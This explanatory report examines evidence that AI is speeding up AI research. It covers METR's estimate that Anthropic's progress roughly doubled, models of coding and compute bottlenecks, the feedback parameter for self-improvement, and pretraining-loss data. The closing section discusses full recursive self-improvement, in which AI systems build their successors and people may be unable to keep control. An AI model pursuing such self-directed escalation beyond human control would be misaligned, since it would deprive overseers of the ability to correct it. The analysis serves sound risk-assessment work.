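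METR repeated the trial with newer models and found that they do speed developers up (*Progress Report*, 2026). But METR now considers this method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them. Using AI on all ten saves 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the remaining six take 11 hours with AI and 12 without, and the measured saving is only 8%. So the true gain was probably larger than the gain in METR's raw data.

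Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If two tasks each take three hours with an agent and two hours by hand, a study that times each task separately finds a 50% slowdown. But a developer who runs both agents at the same time finishes in three hours instead of four.

METR has looked for other methods, including an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own staff. METR's *Notes* describe this analysis as a way to find an upper limit on the gain. An estimate of how long a person would have needed for the same work overstates the time saved, because staff ask agents for things they would never have done by hand.

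In May 2026, METR criticised another staff survey, which Anthropic had used for the opposite purpose. Anthropic's February risk report argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited staff answers about the model as partial evidence. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. In a survey of 20 people, for example, that mistake would shift the result by 5 percentage points.

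METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests of the model and because there were no public reports of the model automating a field of research. It added that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

### How METR arrived at "twice as fast"

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studies that possibility without relying on staff members' estimates of their own speed. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

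The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have gained them since:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points per year since October 2025}}{\text{points per year before}}$$

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A result of 1.9 means the index rose almost as much in the last year as it used to rise in two.

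That interval doesn't account for every choice METR had to make in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Models are also approaching full marks on the benchmarks, which makes the newest ones harder to measure.

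The estimate depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says an earlier estimate without the latest internal models was about 1.7. The released models alone could also fit a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change in speed, but Mowshowitz thinks adding the internal models makes that explanation much less plausible.

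When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 could exaggerate the change. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's scores the better guide.

### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. Computation did grow, but growth at the same rate before and after October 2025 would contribute equally to both periods, so it couldn't explain the acceleration.

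Ruling out one cause doesn't prove that AI was responsible. Anthropic could also have hired better researchers or found an unusually good training method, or the earlier period might have been unusually slow. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic's figures fit this, since Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks was still about 26% that November and it led less than 1% of the work as late as February. The case for AI as the main cause therefore depends on the months after February.

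A proper control would be a second Anthropic with the same staff, ideas and chips but no AI agents. Other AI companies can't serve as controls because they use agents too. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of what caused the acceleration.

The 80% also doesn't mean that AI makes Anthropic's research 80% faster. Suppose progress used to run at 1 unit a year and now runs at 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra unit, progress without it would run at 1.2 units, and AI makes the research 1.67 times as fast ($2/1.2$). Applying the same 80% to METR's other figures gives:

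| Speed compared with the past | Speed without AI's part of the gain | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

These speed-ups would be slightly larger if measured against work done without AI, because researchers already had some AI help in the earlier period.

Most of the gain came from AI working alongside people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. However, researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

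### What Anthropic kept out of the report

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was removed. The missing material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much models improve from better methods, without extra computation), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

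Mowshowitz infers that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public part. That may be right, but METR writes that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can examine the 1.9 figure, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgement on the 80% figure.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access later if it criticises a company's redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, so METR reached no conclusion on that.

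### The dispute over a factor of two

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had made AI research at the company significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The version METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just under a twofold speedup, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two.

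This is consistent with METR's finding that progress has doubled. Anthropic was estimating only the speed-up from AI, which is 1.7 on METR's central figures, while the doubling METR found includes the effects of all causes.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed this threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that the models appeared to have crossed it already. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than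 "less than two".

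## Whether faster coding means faster AI research

METR thinks AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence. The case that coding agents could have such an effect, and that it could grow, rests on three premises:

1. Agents make coding faster.
2. Coding limits AI research, so faster coding makes the research faster.
3. Faster research produces better agents, which speed up the research again.

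Few people still dispute that agents speed up coding. METR's repeated trial found that newer models speed it up, but could not establish by how much. The other two premises are matters of degree, since agents could make research somewhat faster without causing a self-reinforcing acceleration.

### How much faster coding speeds up a project

Suppose coding takes a share $a$ of research time, agents make it $s$ times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. A project that used to take one month now takes $(1-a) + a/s$ months, so research speeds up by

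$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

If coding takes up half of research time and becomes ten times as fast, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research, because the other half of the work remains. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because human code review became a bottleneck once agents were producing more code.

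The formula assumes that every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work. In practice, researchers can change the mix. A team with five ideas for filtering training data might once have spent a week deciding which to build. With agents, it can build all five and compare them, so extra code replaces some of the thinking. Economists call this substitution and measure it with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When coding becomes $s$ times as fast, the amount of code per unit of other work rises by a factor of $s^\sigma$. If $\sigma = 0$, the mix never changes. If $\sigma = 1$, making coding ten times as fast leads to ten times as much code per unit of other work, so researchers spend the same share of their time on coding as before.

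If researchers divide their time in the best way, the speed-up is

$$\left((1-a) + a\,s^{\sigma-1}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

At $\sigma = 0$ this is the same as the first formula, and as $\sigma$ approaches 1 it approaches $s^a$. If coding originally takes half the time:

| Speed of coding | No substitution ($\sigma = 0$) | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma$ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
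| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Instant | 2 | 4 | No limit |

How easily coding can substitute for other research inputs has little effect on the pace of AI research when agents double the speed of coding, but a large effect when they make it a hundred times as fast.

Agents can also speed up work other than coding, such as monitoring runs or analysing results. If they make 90% of research ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 5.3 even without substitution, and the limit rises from 2 to 10. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article by economists in World Commerce Review, similarly argues that tasks only people can do slow AI-driven growth across the whole economy, but that automating new tasks quickly enough can offset this.

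### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026, METR published an argument by Thomas Kwa that works backwards from the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic. If $U$ is the research speed-up, the formulas above imply that the amount of code rises by

$$M = s^\sigma\, U^{1-\sigma}$$

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. Setting $M$ to 8 then gives:

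| $\sigma$ | How much faster coding must be | Time now spent coding | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

Without substitution, the amount of code can rise only as much as research output does, which is at most twofold. An eightfold rise in useful code would therefore mean that there is some substitution. Kwa also considers it implausible that coding has become more than 23 times as fast, or that Anthropic's engineers now spend less than 17% of their time coding, so he concludes that $\sigma$ is above 0.5.

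The research speed-up is nearly the same in every row because two effects cancel out. If $\sigma$ is low, coding must have become extremely fast, but the extra code adds little. If $\sigma$ is high, coding sped up less, but researchers gained more by shifting their time towards it. These effects cancel out only for increases close to eightfold. For the 45-fold increase that Anthropic reported for the third quarter, the same formulas give a research speed-up of 3.7 if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 12 if it is 2. Research speed is therefore much harder to estimate from the larger increase, even if all the code is useful.

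The extra code probably isn't all useful. Ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.8. If Anthropic's code is longer by that factor, the eightfold rise is 4.4-fold after adjusting for length, and the research speed-up at $\sigma = 1$ falls from 2.8 to 2.1.

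Engineers also ask agents for code that they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that half of it might have very little value. Useful code would then have risen 2.7-fold, and research would be about 1.6 times as fast. This would also weaken the conclusion about substitution, since $\sigma$ could be as low as 0.1 with coding at most 23 times as fast.

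Anthropic's figure also covers everyone at the company who contributes code, including people who build products. If product code grew faster than research code, the gain in research is smaller. Kwa still thinks the gain for individual researchers is probably above twofold, though some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time, since each value of $\sigma$ in the table implies a different share of time spent coding.

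### Experiments, judgement and checking

A researcher who works 2.8 times as fast still has to wait for experiments. Suppose one experiment takes a day to plan, two days to code, three days to run and a day to analyse. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the total falls from seven days to 5.2, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The researcher can start other experiments during the three days of waiting, but only if there are enough chips to run them. A shortage of chips may be why the number of experiments at OpenAI levelled off while the amount of code kept growing.

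The rising price of renting computing power is another sign of scarcity. In spring 2026, Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. But he notes that customers' demand for coding products could also explain the rise.

Someone also has to choose which experiments get the chips. Anthropic says its staff now have far more ideas than it can pursue, so better code for a poorly chosen experiment gains little. It argues that this choice matters less than it seems, because great insights are rare and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it.

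That may be true of most of the work, but a small remainder can still limit how fast research goes. Anthropic describes setting directions as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If setting directions takes 5% of the time and doesn't get any faster, research can't speed up more than 20-fold unless other work can substitute for it. That would be an enormous speed-up, but it would still be a limit, whereas Anthropic expects "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never develops good research judgement.

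Checking results can become harder as agents produce more ideas to test. Suppose agents test 1,000 changes to a training method, of which 20 really help. If a small experiment detects all 20 but also wrongly approves 5% of the rest, it passes 69 changes, and 49 of them are useless. Researchers then need larger experiments to find the useful ones, and those require more computing power, the scarcest resource. Anthropic found that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Such review helps with ordinary coding mistakes, but an experiment can be misleading even when its code is correct.

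### Whether researchers can make up for a lack of chips

Researchers can sometimes save computation by thinking harder, for example by designing a smaller experiment that answers the same question. How much chips limit AI research depends on how much computation researchers can save this way.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be for AI progress to double in speed. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from larger training runs. If the growth in training runs doesn't change, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times once she allows for uncertainty about how much of the doubling AI caused. Better methods require both labour and experiments. Cotra weights these equally, with an elasticity of 1, so labour has to speed up by the square of the 2-to-3 range, or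 4 to 9 times.

Todd's arithmetic is similar, though his estimate from the spring is much lower. He calculates that a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. By the same conversion, doubling the speed of progress would take roughly a sixfold gain in productivity, which is in the middle of Cotra's range. Todd and Cotra differ mainly in how productive they think researchers had become when they wrote. Kwa's 2.8-fold gain would make progress about 1.5 times as fast, a little less than the 1.7 times that METR's central figures imply for AI's contribution.

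All these estimates assume that labour can partly replace computation. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computation, a company that can easily replace labour with computation should buy much more computation per employee. The strength of that response gives the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computation.

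The researchers estimated that the elasticity of substitution between employees and computation was 2.58. This means that if wages doubled relative to computing prices, companies would use six times as much computation per employee, so the two would be easy to substitute. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the researchers assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more computation, so a company with twice as many chips may not be able to run any more experiments. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

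The data, which consist of 27 yearly observations, don't show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training. That assumption determines the number of near-frontier experiments, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

The disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size test. But some methods help substantially only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a model design that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. A team that tested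 it only at the small size might drop it. Agents could help by getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, but writing more code wouldn't by itself give them that ability.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides some evidence about what small experiments can find. Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Agents can write programs that clean and select data, so much of the work of improving data may suit them. But part of the gain from data came from collecting more of the web, and the models were far too small to show whether the split between data and methods is the same for the largest models.

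### When faster research feeds on itself

Better agents can keep accelerating research only if their contribution grows faster than new improvements become harder to find. The two rates are compared using $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI a company gets from the same amount of computation.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling requires $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the last. Twice the workforce therefore needs

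$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

times as long. If $r$ is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times the effort of the one before and takes 0.89 times as long, so progress accelerates. If $r$ is 0.7, it needs 2.69 times the effort and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows even though AI does all the work. If the first doubling takes six months:

| $r$ | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
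|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 20 months | 87 months | 27 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With an $r$ of 1.2, the calculation gives infinite efficiency after 55 months. That can't happen, so some other limit must apply before then. The early doublings get shorter only gradually, so an $r$ just above 1 could be hard to distinguish from steady progress for some time.

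Researchers estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency rises eightfold (three doublings) while effort rises fourfold (two doublings), $r$ is 1.5. Whitfill and Wu cite work by Erdil and colleagues (2024), which found that $r$ could be above 1, though the evidence from different fields was mixed. The published estimates therefore don't settle whether $r$ is above or below the threshold.

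Davidson says such estimates may also be too high, because companies greatly increased their training computation after discovering new methods, which made some of those methods more valuable. With a fixed number of chips, this extra gain would disappear. He thinks the error is small, because companies probably measure efficiency gains over a few months, when computation grows only a little. The error is larger in his hypothetical example, which covers a full year. Measured efficiency rises 3.3-fold, but it would have risen 2.5-fold with constant computation. That would lower an $r$ of 1.2 to about 0.9, from just above the threshold to just below it.

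The threshold of 1 also assumes that AI researchers can easily replace extra computation. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the condition depends on the elasticity between labour and computation:

| Elasticity | What a self-feeding acceleration requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | $r$ above 1 |
| Exactly 1, with labour and computation equally important | $r$ above 2 |
| Below 1 | New ideas must become easier to find as software improves |

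With an elasticity of exactly 1, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips increases research effort by only about 40% (a factor of $\sqrt{2}$), so $r$ has to be higher. With an elasticity below 1, the fixed number of chips eventually limits progress however many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu consider it implausible that ideas would become easier to find, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

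A rapid acceleration therefore requires both a high enough $r$ and enough ways to save computation. Cotra writes that if the current acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But she adds that faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping progress at twice its old speed requires ever more help from AI. She guesses that the necessary gain in labour had risen to about tenfold after several months. Sceptics expect a shortage of experiments to prevent a rapid acceleration.

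*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, distinguishes full automation from what it calls self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips. AI could do all the research without causing this acceleration, as in the example where $r$ is 0.7. In a METR note with the same title, two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), list possible obstacles, including data, computation and experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates "very loose" and are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up improvements in methods.

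Rapid progress doesn't prove that such a feedback loop exists either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop's strength to the reproduction number of an epidemic. If the number is above 1, each improvement adds more to further progress than the growing difficulty takes away, and the gains compound. If it is below 1, the gains fade, though progress can still be fast for other reasons. The number can also rise above 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

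### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published data on pretraining loss that could show whether research methods have started to improve faster. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that developers calculate it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next, then averaging the results. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 25% gives 1.39, so a lower loss means better prediction.

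OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that models assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

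This doesn't mean that research became seven times as fast. The ratio is large because loss fell so slowly in the earlier period, even though AI as a whole wasn't progressing slowly then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later training. GPT-4.5, a larger model from that period, had already reached about the same loss as GPT-5.5. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's main models to a level the company had already reached.

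gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation in *gw's Shortform* that doesn't depend on AI speeding up research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, gw points out, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied a backlog of human research and then used computing power that it had been unable to exploit. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but thinks it should be the baseline for judging other explanations.

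The chart doesn't include how much computation each model's training used, so nobody can separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the chart's shape is a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text, and it may not have corrected for a change in how GPT-4o and later models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress. The change wouldn't explain a large fall among the 2026 models if they all divide text in the same way.

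Data from Anthropic suggest that an explanation specific to OpenAI is incomplete. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. A report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes a large fall in loss with an internal model from November. It also quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations each, often far less. That makes ever larger training runs a less likely explanation for Anthropic's progress, though his statement doesn't cover the unreleased November model.

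Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) finds that among open-weight models, which anyone can download, capability still rose at the same loss, about half as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall.

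Reinforcement learning could explain part of Anthropic's acceleration too. A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up by about as much in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, so Anthropic's may be the same improvement from reinforcement learning, arriving later. This explanation fits the timing better than AI assistance does, since Claude still led very little of Anthropic's research at that point. But it can't explain the fall in pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

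The explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should start to fall more slowly once the backlog and the spare computing power run out. If AI is now finding better methods, the rapid fall could continue without an equally rapid rise in computation. Lorica reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of such discoveries could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work.

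### Anthropic's three scenarios

In *When AI builds itself*, published before these data, Anthropic describes three possible futures:

| Scenario | What happens to AI research | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The trend stalls | Models stop improving quickly, but today's abilities spread through the economy | Research judgement, chips, energy or an unforeseen obstacle |
| Efficiency gains compound | AI does most of the work, while people set directions and judge results | The parts of the work that haven't sped up |
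| Full recursive self-improvement | AI systems design and build their successors | Computation, and how quickly AI finds ways to use it better |

Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has yet stopped improving. That is only moderate evidence, since a shortage of chips or good ideas might not show up in the measurements until it was already slowing progress. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading for the second scenario, in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. A hundredfold gain would require nearly all of the work to speed up. If people still had to do even 2% of it at their old pace, and nothing could substitute for that part, the gain could not exceed 50-fold.

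The third scenario removes that human limit but not the limit on computation. Even if AI systems build their successors, each generation could improve more slowly than the last if $r$ is too low or the systems can't make up for a shortage of experiments. Anthropic says it would probably be good to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, because it doesn't know whether people could keep control of systems that build their own successors. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.
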